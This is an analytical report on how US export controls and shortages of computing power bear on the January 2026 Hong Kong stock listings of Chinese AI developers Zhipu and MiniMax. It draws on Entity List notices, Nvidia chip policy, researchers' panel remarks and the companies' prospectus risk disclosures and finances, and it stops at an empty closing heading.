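# US chip export controls and computing shortages as risks in the Zhipu and MiniMax stock market listings

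## The two companies and the US rules they faced in January 2026

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese developers of large AI models that answer questions, write software and generate video. Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax's followed the next day. Both companies lose far more money than they earn, and both depend on advanced chips whose sale to China the United States restricts. Investors rushed to buy the shares anyway. Around the same time, analysts and several leading Chinese researchers, including Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie, warned that Chinese firms had too little computing power and that the gap with US models might be widening. How serious a risk this was for the two companies depends first on what they do and which US rules applied to them.

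Zhipu, the older of the two companies, grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing and was founded in 2019 (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). In 2022 it released GLM-130B, a Chinese-English model that anyone could download, and a year later it released a chatbot. It sells mostly to Chinese businesses and public bodies, which either install its models on their own machines or pay to use them online. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu on the listing, ranks it by 2024 revenue as China's largest independent developer of general-purpose large models and the second-largest overall. That revenue was only about $43 million, against a net loss of about $408 million. The company listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology and became Z.AI Co., Ltd. in July 2026, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*.

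MiniMax, a Shanghai company, started in December 2021 (Liu, 2025, *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*) and earns most of its revenue from consumers. In its summary for investors, MiniMax reported revenue of $53.4 million for the first nine months of 2025. About two-thirds came from two products: Talkie (Xingye in China), an app for conversation with AI characters, and Hailuo AI, which generates video. Another 29% came from businesses and software developers, most of whom pay by usage to call MiniMax's models from their own programs. More than 70% of revenue came from outside China (Liao, 2025, *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*). The net loss for the same nine months was $512 million, although part of MiniMax's losses reflects accounting changes in the value of its financial liabilities rather than cash spent.

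Firms like these use chips for training and for inference. In training, the developer feeds a model trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, until its predictions improve. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and inference takes two. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips at issue in these listings, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, so 4,000 of them would need about six weeks. The developer must repeat training for each new model, and failed experiments use computing time too. Inference takes less computing per token, but it continues for as long as the model is in use and grows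 with every customer. Both jobs use the same stock of chips, so a company that runs short has to choose between serving current users and training its next model.

Zhipu and MiniMax have far less capital and fewer chips to work with than their US rivals, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Challengers Test Appetite for China AI With Twin IPOs* (2026). MiniMax compensates partly by using a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only a fraction of the model for each token. This means fewer operations per answer, but developers with more chips can use the same design.

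### How US controls reach a Chinese AI developer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A supplier needs a licence to send certain items that are "subject to the EAR" to China. The phrase covers goods shipped from the US, US-made items wherever they are, foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content, and some foreign goods made with US technology or software. Nvidia designs its chips in California and has them made in Taiwan, but its advanced chips still fall under the EAR.

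The most direct limit is on the chips themselves. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences for chips above a performance threshold. The main measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 runs at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold is 4,800, with lower limits for chips that have high performance for their area. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market with a score of about 2,370, well below the threshold. A Chinese company could also try to design its own powerful chip and order it from a factory abroad. BIS tightened the checks that contract chipmakers and packaging firms must make on such orders in an interim rule that took effect on 16 January 2025 (Bureau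 of Industry and Security, 2025).

In December 2024 BIS also placed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of related software, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Zhipu and MiniMax buy no lithography machines, so these rules affect them indirectly. They limit how many AI chips Huawei and other Chinese designers can get made, and therefore how many a developer can buy or rent in China when it cannot get Nvidia's. China retaliated by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are minerals used in electronics, according to Holland & Knight (2024).

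The Entity List, by contrast, names buyers. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, adds companies by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. Suppliers need a licence to provide a listed company with the items its entry specifies, often everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary software and office electronics. Many entries also carry a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS will refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

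Some entries also have a "footnote 4", which extends the licence requirement for those buyers to certain foreign-made goods that would not otherwise be "subject to the EAR". On 16 January 2025, BIS applied it to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and 15 related entries. BIS accused them of helping to develop advanced chips for weapons and surveillance and of posing a risk of diversion to Huawei (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions to the Entity List*, 2025).

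### Zhipu on the Entity List

The US government added Zhipu to the Entity List on the same day, through a separate notice in its official journal, the Federal Register (2025). The notice covers ten companies in the group. Six are in Beijing, including the parent, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, whose listed aliases include "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology". The other four are in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The committee said it listed the companies because they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It cited no examples, contracts or customers. All items subject to the EAR require a licence, with a presumption of denial.

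Zhipu had protested the day before in a statement that Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* published in full. The company said the decision had no factual basis and argued that it would not materially affect the business, because Zhipu already had the core technology for large models from end to end. This argument addresses know-how, but the Entity List also restricts hardware, and the statement did not mention chips.

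The official notice does not give Zhipu the footnote 4 designation, although Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, also reported that it did. Each of Sophgo's entries carries the footnote and cites the EAR section on foreign-made goods, while Zhipu's ten entries do neither. The newsletter probably confused two notices published on the same day. The mistake makes little difference for the most important chips, since BIS already applies its advanced-chip rules to foreign-made products bound for any Chinese company. It would matter more for less advanced foreign-made equipment, which footnote 4 could have blocked but an ordinary listing may not. Zhipu faces a further obstacle in Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. OpenSanctions' *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd* shows that the company is also on Taiwan's own export control list.

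MiniMax was not on the Entity List when it went public. Neither of the January 2025 notices names it, and its sanctions lawyers had advised that the group had not been subject to sanctions. Suppliers could therefore sell it ordinary US goods without the licence that Zhipu's suppliers needed. The performance limits still applied, because they depend on where a buyer is headquartered, regardless of whether it is on the Entity List.

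BIS's "Affiliate Rule" was meant to extend the Entity List to any company owned 50% or more by listed parties, but the US government had suspended it until November 2026. In January 2026, the list therefore still applied only to parties it named, and did not cover a Zhipu subsidiary that the notice did not mention.

### Nvidia's H20 and H200 in the weeks around the listings

Nvidia's sales to China depended on more than the performance thresholds, because Washington had changed its policy twice within a year. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China, saying the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In August it began granting licences after Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for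 a 25% share.

The announcement did not amend the EAR, so license applications for the H200 still faced a presumption of denial when Zhipu and MiniMax began trading. BIS issued the new policy on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. It moved chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set limit to case-by-case review.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes the new policy's conditions. The policy covers only exports from the United States. Nvidia's chips are made abroad, so a seller must import them, pay a 25% duty and then export them. Applicants must also supply certifications and shipment figures for the product. Applications to re-export the chips from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

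This opened a possible route to better chips for MiniMax, or for a cloud company that rents computing power to it. Zhipu gained much less, because the softer policy covered a type of chip and any direct sale to Zhipu would still have faced the presumption of denial under its Entity List entry. Zhipu could still hope that other Chinese firms would get more H200s and that this would ease the general shortage.

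Chinese companies also faced pressure from their own government not to buy Nvidia chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and over the following weeks officials discouraged companies from buying it. The effect seems to have been large, as Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October. On 7 January 2026, the day before Zhipu's debut, the news site *The Information* reported that Beijing had asked some technology companies to halt H200 orders. About a week later Reuters reported that customs officials had told agents the H200 was not permitted. China had published no formal ban, and it was unclear how long the pressure would last. A Chinese developer that wanted H200s in early January therefore needed both a US licence, under a policy not yet in force, and its own government's tolerance.

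### Listing under Chapter 18C

To list on the Hong Kong exchange, a company normally has to pass one of three financial tests, based on profit, revenue, cash flow and market value. Chapter 18C of the Listing Rules, in force since 2023, lets "Specialist Technology Companies" in fields such as AI list without passing any of them. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed under this chapter. MiniMax had to warn on the cover of its listing document that shares in such companies carry a high risk of volatile prices and inflated valuations, because the companies are hard to value.

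MiniMax also counted as a "Pre-Commercial Company", a label for firms with less than HK$250 million of revenue in their latest financial year. Its 2024 revenue of $30.5 million, or about HK$238 million, was just below that threshold. The label carries a further warning that the company has a higher risk of corporate failure if it cannot bring in enough outside funding or revenue after the listing.

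An applicant first goes before the exchange's listing committee. MiniMax passed its hearing on 17 December 2025 and then published a near-final draft prospectus, its *Post Hearing Information Pack*, which does not offer shares for sale. The public offer can start only after the company has registered a prospectus with the Registrar of Companies, and investors are supposed to rely on that document alone. Hong Kong law requires the prospectus to contain enough information for a reasonable person to form a justified opinion of the shares and the company's finances. In practice, this means a description of the business, audited accounts, the planned use of the money and the risks that the company considers material, meaning important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. The exchange and the securities regulator take no responsibility for the contents. Each company and its advisers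 therefore initially decided how much to emphasise US export controls, and both companies played them down.

Zhipu sold its shares at a fixed price that valued it at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). MiniMax set a price range and chose the final price after applications closed. Each company initially reserved about 5% of its offer for the Hong Kong public and the rest for institutions. The trading dates come from two HKEX notices, one for each company.

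| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Public offer opened | 30 December 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
| Applications closed | 5 January 2026 | 6 January 2026 |
| Price per share | HK$116.20 | HK$151 to HK$165 |
| Shares initially on offer | 37.4 million | 25.4 million |
| Trading began | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| On the US Entity List | Yes, since January 2025 | No |

Members of the public who applied for shares in either company had to commit their money at least a week before BIS put the new H200 policy in writing.

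## The warning: too little computing power to catch up

The best-known warning about the gap with US models came after both companies had listed, too late for anyone who had applied for shares. Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie and other leading Chinese researchers spoke at AGI-Next, a meeting in Beijing, on Saturday 10 January 2026. Only people who traded the shares from Monday 12 January could take their remarks into account.

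Tang, Zhipu's chief scientist, gave the warning at a meeting his company hosted with Tsinghua University. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an English translation of the speeches and panel, cut to about half the length of the Chinese transcript. The other speakers included Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), who led technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist in December.

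News reports tended to merge these speakers' views. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported that officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu all cautioned that the sector lacked the resources to rival OpenAI and Anthropic. GDN Online's report on the same panel carried the opposite message, that China could narrow the gap. The speakers disagreed with each other and gave different reasons for concern.

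### Tang Jie on open and closed models

Tang's keynote was mostly about how Zhipu builds its models. Towards the end he said that recent open releases might make people think China had overtaken the United States, but that "our gap might still be widening". His reason was that most large American models are closed.

*AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (Du, 2026) reports that by the end of 2025 Chinese models held nearly all of the top five places among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis, a widely used leaderboard. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, available over the internet but not for download, so those models don't compete in that ranking. A Chinese developer could therefore come first among open models while falling further behind the best model overall.

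This explains why success with open models might mislead people, but it doesn't show that the gap was growing. Tang offered no measurement, and the strength of his claim depends on the translation. The introduction to another English version of the panel, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), has Tang saying only that the gap "may not have narrowed".

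Tang said little about chips. In these two English versions, he never mentioned export controls or Zhipu's own supply. He mentioned GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, only to compare universities with companies. He said that a few years earlier, companies had ten thousand GPUs while a university had one or none. He thought the gap had since narrowed to perhaps tenfold, which would let academics contribute new ideas.

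He also doubted that simply adding computing power was the best approach. He said developers could increase their training data from 10 terabytes to 30 and then 100, but might spend one or two billion for very little improvement. He called this the "dumbest" way to scale up, but accepted that it still raises the limit of what models can do. He wanted developers to measure "intelligence efficiency", the gain in ability per unit of investment. Zhipu would probably keep scaling in 2026 anyway, while also working on new model designs.

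Tang came closest to describing a shortage when he responded to Lin at the end of the panel, but the translations of his response again differ. In Geopolitechs' version, he agrees that "compute is tied up in delivery", meaning work for customers. In ChinaTalk's version, Lin himself is tied up with delivery. Tang's remarks are therefore good evidence that a Zhipu insider worried about the gap, but weak evidence that chip controls caused it.

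### Lin Junyang on computing power and the odds

Lin made the computing argument when the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked the panel how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's leading AI company in three to five years. Lin called this a dangerous question because speakers at such events are not supposed to be discouraging. He said US computing power might exceed China's by "one to two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times. He added that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into research for the next generation of models, while Chinese developers used most of theirs "just fulfilling delivery requirements".

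If a Chinese developer also spends a larger share of its computing power on customers, the gap in research is wider than the gap in total computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that a US developer has 100 units of computing power and spends half on research, while a Chinese developer has 10 units and needs 8 for its customers. The US developer has 10 times as much in total, but 25 times as much for research (50 units against 2). If the Chinese developer's customers then want a quarter more, it has nothing left for research. Fast sales growth, which investors usually welcome, can therefore hurt a developer that can't get more chips.

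Research needs spare computing capacity because many experiments fail. Lin said that in Qwen's early work, his team tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it couldn't run every experiment on one with 7 billion. The larger model would have needed nearly four times as much computing for the same data. Small tests save money, but a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

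Lin's figure of 10 to 100 times was a rough guess, and the upper end looks too high for the two countries as a whole. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, put China's AI buildout at about 15–20% of US investment, which would mean the United States was spending five to seven times as much. The gap in computing power could be wider, since US companies had already accumulated more chips and could buy better ones. A tenfold gap between the countries seems plausible, though the gap between particular companies might reach 100 times.

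When Li pressed him for a probability, Lin said 20% and added that this was "already very optimistic". Several outlets reported less than 20%, including The Decoder in *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Liu's *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* quoted him as saying "Below 20 percent".

A larger difference is that Lin was answering a question about which company would lead, while Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) applied the number to leadership in the next "paradigm", a new basic approach to building AI. The article also attributed the estimate to several speakers, but in both English versions of the panel, only Lin gives a number.

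Lin's 20% estimate also covers all Chinese companies combined. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were competing for the same position, so anyone who accepted the estimate should have given Zhipu or MiniMax much lower odds of leading the world.

Lin did see some advantages in having few GPUs. He said it forces developers to make their algorithms and hardware work well together, whereas developers with plenty sometimes waste them. He also hoped that Chinese companies could design models and chips jointly, although his own experience showed how hard this is. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models would still use the transformer, the standard design for language models, in three years, the time it took to produce a new chip. He couldn't tell them, and he now regrets not pushing harder for joint design. Asked whether the widening gap in computing power frightened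 him, Lin replied that he cared more about solving real problems than about being the best in the world.

### Yao Shunyu on lithography and risk

Yao thought the chance of a Chinese company leading was "quite high". He said Chinese teams quickly copy a method once somebody has shown that it works, and often improve on it, as Chinese manufacturers did with electric vehicles.

He attached conditions to this. If computing power became the bottleneck, China would have to overcome it, and the main obstacles were the software developers use to program chips and the capacity to make chips, especially lithography machines. These machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the most advanced chips need a type that uses extreme ultraviolet light. China had built a prototype, but people familiar with it told Reuters that it might not produce working chips until 2030, GDN Online reported. That would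 be near the end of the period Yao was asked about. He did think China was already strong in electricity and infrastructure.

Yao gave more weight to people's willingness to take risks than to hardware. He said Chinese researchers preferred problems that others had already shown to be solvable. They could work out pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, within months once someone else had proved it possible. Fewer wanted to work on long-term memory or on models that keep learning after release, where nobody knew whether an approach would succeed. Yao said Chinese teams needed "very few GPUs" to do well once a paradigm existed, and that the core question was whether they could create one.

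He blamed this caution on the economy, the business environment and culture. Lin's account suggests another cause, since a team that spends nearly all its computing power on customers has little left for experiments that might fail. If so, more chips would also make researchers bolder. Tang was more hopeful, because he thought younger researchers and founders already took real risks, and that the government could help by giving them more time for innovation.

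### From scarce chips to losses for shareholders

The argument that US export controls threaten Zhipu's and MiniMax's shareholders rests on three claims: more computing power makes better models, the controls limit how much computing power Chinese developers can get, and better models win revenue. Each of the three researchers supported different parts of this argument, but in the English versions, none of the speakers says that the controls made either company's shares a bad investment.

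| Premise | Tang | Lin | Yao |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing makes better models | Yes, but with falling returns | Yes | Yes, especially for business tasks |
| US controls limit computing | Did not mention controls | Said computing was scarce, without blaming controls | Indirectly, through lithography |
| Better models win revenue | Did not address it directly | Cared more about usefulness than rank | Yes for business customers, much less for consumers |

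The first premise is the least controversial, though the speakers disagreed about how much extra computing is worth. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, told the meeting that a new training technique had made its Kimi model twice as efficient at learning from tokens. Halving the tokens needed halves the training computation, but this only makes up for a twofold gap in computing power, and US developers can use similar techniques. Falling returns from extra computing would help China more, because a developer loses less by lacking chips if ten times as many would bring only a small improvement. Wallstreetcn identified falling returns as one of China's best chances to overtake.

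Support for the second premise comes mainly from analysts. The Decoder and Semafor both reported that the speakers cited US export controls, but nobody names the controls in either English version of the panel. Yao's comment on lithography comes closest. Both versions are condensed, so they may omit a passing mention.

Paul Triolo, a technology expert at the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge, told Liu that AI developers who turn to Chinese chipmakers "can't get the volume", because US restrictions also stop those chipmakers from expanding production. Chris McGuire similarly argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls were holding Huawei back and that it was falling further behind Nvidia.

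But money could also be the problem. Lin calls Chinese developers "relatively constrained" in ChinaTalk's account and "relatively strapped for cash" in GDN Online's. If cash were the main limit, the listings would have helped a lot, since they raised about $560 million for Zhipu and $620 million for MiniMax. Luke James, in 3DTested's *Qwen boss says Chinese AI models have 'less than 20%' chance*, argued that this money could pay engineers and rent data centres but could not create advanced GPUs or high-bandwidth memory.

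A shortage of money and US export controls probably both limited the two companies' access to computing power. Their combined listing proceeds were less than 1% of the $139 billion that Rhodium Group expected China to invest in AI in 2026, so they would have been small buyers even without the controls. The controls also reduced how much computing power they could buy with each dollar.

Nick Patience, an AI analyst at the research group Futurum, was concerned with this second effect. He told the news agency AFP that the challenge was "the high cost of computing under sanctions", along with the need to innovate under strict regulation (Wang, 2026, *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains*). Another analyst in the same article estimated that developers using domestic chips need two to four times as much computing power for training. Higher costs can hurt shareholders even if a company's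 models keep up with its competitors'. Zhipu and MiniMax had little room for higher costs, since both were already "burning cash faster than they can generate sustainable revenue streams", according to Poe Zhao, who writes the newsletter *Hello China Tech*.

Yao gave the clearest case for the third premise. He described a worker on $200,000 a year with ten tasks a day. The best model might complete eight or nine, and a weaker one five or six. The worker has to check everything because they don't know in advance which tasks the weaker model will get wrong. Many Americans would therefore rather pay $200 a month for the best model than $20 or $50 for the next one down. Yao expected this difference to grow. Most consumers, by contrast, use a chatbot as a better search engine and hardly notice when it improves at advanced mathematics.

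On this account, a widening gap should hurt Zhipu, which sells to businesses, more than MiniMax, which makes consumer apps. But the effect also depends on each company's competitors. MiniMax earns most of its revenue outside China, where customers can easily choose a US model. Zhipu's customers are mostly in China, where Yao noted that Anthropic's model, Claude, may not be available. A Chinese company can make money there without matching the best US models, as long as it keeps up with its domestic rivals.

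Zhipu had reason to worry about those rivals too. According to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, Beijing gave its first approvals to order Nvidia's H200 in January, to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, for about 400,000 chips. Similar purchases were very hard for Zhipu because it was on the Entity List. Zhipu could therefore lose customers in China because of the controls, even if the gap between the US and China stayed the same.

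### Reasons to stress or play down the gap

An unnamed analyst suggested to Semafor that the speakers were trying to persuade Beijing to allow H200 purchases. The timing fits, since Beijing's reported pause on H200 orders was only days old. Quartz described the pause as a way to prevent a last-minute rush while officials decided on access. Lin's and Yao's employers were then among the first to get approval. But the timing and the approvals are weak evidence of lobbying, because Beijing was reportedly already close to approving the imports and Yao's forecast was hopeful.

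The lobbying explanation fits Tang less well. Zhipu had little prospect of buying H200s directly, and a warning from its own chief scientist two days after its debut could have put off investors. People are usually more believable when they speak against their own interest. Still, Zhipu had already raised its money by then, and Tang was talking about the whole country's models rather than Zhipu's. He also proposed more efficient methods as the answer, which Zhipu said it was working on. He may also have wanted more government support for researchers, since he asked for help with their working environment.

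Other audiences gave Chinese companies a reason to sound confident. Customers want a supplier that will keep up, and US officials may treat complaints about scarce chips as proof that the controls work. McGuire, for example, used Huawei's weakness to argue for keeping them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a major Chinese AI conference later in the year, found that removal from the Entity List was the goodwill gesture Chinese participants most often requested from Washington. They presented it as a small concession for the United States. That claim is more convincing if being on the list does little practical harm, so a company hoping for removal has a reason to play down the effects.

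## What the companies told investors about chips and sanctions

Zhipu published its prospectus on 30 December 2025 and MiniMax followed a day later. Zhipu told investors that being on the Entity List had not materially harmed it, but named its dependence on outside suppliers of computing power as a major risk. MiniMax, which was not on the list, began its risk factors with its losses, a US copyright lawsuit and its competitors.

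### Zhipu's claim of no material effect

Zhipu accepted that its US Entity List designation restricted its access to goods, software and technology subject to the EAR. But it said it "did not rely on any EAR item" from January 2022 to June 2025, the period its accounts covered, and that the designation had therefore not materially harmed its business or finances.

The claim in the prospectus went much further than the company's January 2025 statement, reported by Zhang. That statement was based on the company's know-how, while the prospectus claim also covers chips and servers.

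The directors expected no material harm "in the near future" either, provided that the United States did not expand the EAR restrictions or add more companies to the Entity List. This was a big assumption after a year in which Washington had twice changed its policy on Nvidia's sales to China. The restrictions could also expand in November 2026, when the suspension of the Affiliate Rule was due to end. The rule could then apply to Zhipu's subsidiaries in Singapore and Hong Kong, and to several companies Zhipu had set up in China since January 2025.

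The condition also covers what happens to other companies. If BIS listed one of the firms that rent computing power to Zhipu, that firm would struggle to get new chips, and that could hurt Zhipu even if its own status didn't change.

Zhipu's sanctions lawyers, King & Wood Mallesons, were more definite than its directors. As Zhipu summarised their advice, the designation "does not and will not cause" the group any material harm. This wording has no time limit and omits the directors' condition, although it rests on the same facts. The directors' conditional version was the better guide for investors, because sanctions lawyers can judge whether a server is subject to the EAR or whether its seller needs a licence, but are less well placed to predict whether Zhipu will find enough computing power to train a competitive model in 2028.

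Both versions also relied on evidence from a short period. Zhipu was on the list for only the last five and a half months of a three-and-a-half-year period. Its agreements with computing suppliers generally ran for one to four years, so it had probably signed many of those in force in early 2025 before it was put on the list. The directors confirmed that nothing had materially worsened between June and the publication of the prospectus. Still, a year without visible damage is weak evidence about what happens when those agreements expire and the company needs more chips.

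### Renting computing power from other companies

The summary of Zhipu's prospectus lists twelve major risks. The fifth is that the company relies on third parties for computing resources, so a disruption or a change in prices could hurt its business. None of the twelve mentions export controls, and the only regulation they cover is China's. The Entity List appears about ten pages later, under a separate heading.

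Both of Zhipu's statements can be true, because the Entity List restricts the supply of items to Zhipu, while Zhipu mostly buys a service. If Zhipu pays to use a Beijing cloud company's servers over a network, it receives no chips, so it could say that it relied on no EAR item whether the servers contained Nvidia chips or only Chinese ones. These two cases carry very different risks, and the summary does not name a chip or chipmaker that would show which applies. Zhipu said that its models run on a range of clouds and chips, and elsewhere it has described adapting them to domestic hardware. This suggests that it had at least prepared to use Chinese chips.

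Zhipu depended heavily on rented computing. In the first half of 2025, its five largest suppliers all sold it computing services, worth RMB780 million, or half of its total purchases. Four were in Beijing and one was in Jiaxing, near Shanghai. The largest accounted for only 13.4% of purchases, so Zhipu could probably have coped with losing any one of them. But buying from five Chinese suppliers gives little protection against a shortage that affects them all.

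Zhipu had previously bought much more equipment. Four of its five largest suppliers sold it computing hardware in 2023, one did in 2024, and none did in the first half of 2025. The change began before Zhipu was added to the US Entity List, so the sanction can't fully explain it. Renting may also have been cheaper or faster.

Zhipu's claim that it "did not rely on any EAR item" is hardest to reconcile with its early work. The claim covers 2022, when researchers trained GLM-130B on 96 Nvidia servers with eight A100 chips each, according to their technical paper. Those servers may have belonged to someone else, and whether they counted as EAR items at the time is a legal question. But Nvidia hardware clearly mattered to the model that helped establish Zhipu's reputation, and an investor who read only the claim would not have known this.

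The two statements are also in tension when applied to the future. Zhipu's suppliers have to replace old chips and add new ones, and the US performance limits apply to those suppliers too. If they can't get enough chips, they can charge more to rent out the ones they have. Zhipu would then pay for the controls through higher rental bills, which would appear in its accounts as an ordinary increase in computing costs.

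Zhipu reported that its suppliers had not changed their prices significantly or delivered late during the period, which supports its position at least up to June 2025. This doesn't show how much the controls harmed the company, because the accounts can't include models that Zhipu would have trained with better chips. Zhipu could correctly report that the sanctions listing had not reduced its revenue even if it had fallen well behind where it might have been.

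### Computing costs in Zhipu's accounts

Zhipu spent RMB84.4 million on research and development in 2022 and RMB2,195.4 million (about $300 million) in 2024, seven times its revenue that year. It spent another RMB1,594.7 million in the first half of 2025, more than eight times its revenue in those six months.

Zhipu said that computing fees were a substantial portion of its research spending, and its supplier figures give a rough minimum for that share. It bought RMB780 million of computing services from its top five suppliers in early 2025. At most RMB36 million of that went on serving paying customers, since that was the total for computing fees in its cost of revenue. The remaining RMB744 million equals 47% of research spending, and the same calculation for 2024 gives 44%. Purchases don't match expenses exactly, because a company can pay in advance. But the true share was probably higher,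 since smaller suppliers are likely to have sold Zhipu computing too.

A rise in the price of computing would therefore have hurt Zhipu's research much more than its existing sales. Computing fees rose from 22.1% of its cost of revenue in 2024 to 37.6% in the first half of 2025, but the amount was still small because 84.8% of revenue came from models that Zhipu installed on customers' own machines. These customers supplied the chips for inference, and Zhipu's gross margin on the work, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 59.1%.

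Its cloud business, in which Zhipu provides the computing power, was much less profitable:

| Gross margin | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed on customers' machines | 53.6% | 68.2% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Cloud | 76.1% | 31.0% | 3.4% | -0.4% |

A margin of -0.4% means that Zhipu spent RMB100.40 to earn RMB100 from its cloud business, before research, marketing or office costs. Expensive computing could explain this, but so could price cuts, as Chinese developers were competing hard for cloud customers. In either case, growth in the cloud business was adding nothing to gross profit.

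This mattered because Zhipu was focusing its sales on the cloud. It reported that customers used an average of 4.2 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. When Zhipu installed models on customers' own machines, it avoided much of the cost of inference, though those customers also needed chips. As its cloud business grew, Zhipu would have to secure more computing power itself.

### How long Zhipu's money would last

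Zhipu had RMB8,943.1 million (about $1.3 billion) in cash, short-term investments and committed bank facilities at the end of October 2025. In the first half of the year it used an average of RMB327.3 million a month. This "burn rate" covers cash used to run the business, equipment purchases, lease payments, and net purchases of certain investments. At that rate, the money would last 27.3 months, until early 2028.

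Zhipu expected the listing to bring in another HK$4,173.4 million after costs, or about RMB3,785.3 million. It planned to spend 70% of this on research and set aside 10% for general needs.

| Money available | RMB million | Months at RMB327.3 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, investments and bank facilities | 8,943.1 | 27.3 |
| With the 10% of proceeds for general needs | 9,321.6 | 28.5 |
| With all net proceeds | 12,728.4 | 38.9 |

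The listing therefore extended Zhipu's funding by nearly a year, to about January 2029. This estimate is probably optimistic because it counts bank facilities, which Zhipu would have to repay if it drew on them. It also assumes no significant growth in staff and no substantial capital investment, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to compete at the frontier of AI. The burn rate had already risen by 68% from its 2024 average of RMB194.5 million a month.

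Higher computing costs could shorten the period a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that computing accounts for half of the monthly burn and that scarcer or less efficient chips double the cost of the same work. The burn rate would rise to RMB491 million a month, and all the money in the last row would run out in about 26 months instead of 39. Zhipu would then have to raise more money or train less, and existing shareholders would lose out either way. A shortage under the existing rules could have this effect even without a breach of the condition in the prospectus.

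### MiniMax's risks

MiniMax listed its losses as its first risk factor. Its operating expenses grew from $14.4 million in 2022 to $290.4 million in 2024, mainly because it spent more on outside cloud services for training. Like Zhipu, it depended on chips that other companies owned.

The next risk was copyright. Studios including Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued MiniMax in California in September 2025 over its video generator, Hailuo AI. MiniMax put the worst case at $75 million (about 500 works at $150,000 each) plus a possible court order against it. The risks listed after copyright were competition, misuse of its models, research spending that might not pay off, and its short operating history.

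MiniMax warned that many competitors had more money, data and technical resources for training and infrastructure. This is related to export controls, but MiniMax did not list those first among its risks. The order of risk factors is a weak guide to their size. The potential cost of a lawsuit is easier to estimate than that of a chip shortage, but in this case the estimate was only about 15% of MiniMax's net loss for the first nine months of 2025. Losing access to enough computing power could easily cost more.

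MiniMax spent $189.0 million on research in 2024 and $180.3 million, or about $20 million a month, in the first nine months of 2025. Before it increased the size of its offer, it expected net proceeds of about HK$3,818 million ($490 million), enough for about two years of research at the 2025 rate. MiniMax planned to spend 70% of the proceeds on developing models over five years, which comes to less than $6 million a month. The listing would cover less than a third of research spending even if computing costs stayed the same. MiniMax also had about $1.1 billion in total assets at the end of September 2025.

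MiniMax's gross margin was improving, from -24.7% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2024 and 23.3% in the first nine months of 2025. But MiniMax provides its apps online, so it has to pay for inference itself. It earned about $12 million in gross profit in those nine months, after $41 million in direct costs. A 30% increase in those costs, with prices unchanged, would have eliminated the gross profit. In Zhipu's existing business, computing fees for serving customers could have more than tripled before its gross profit ran out.

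### Which company was more exposed

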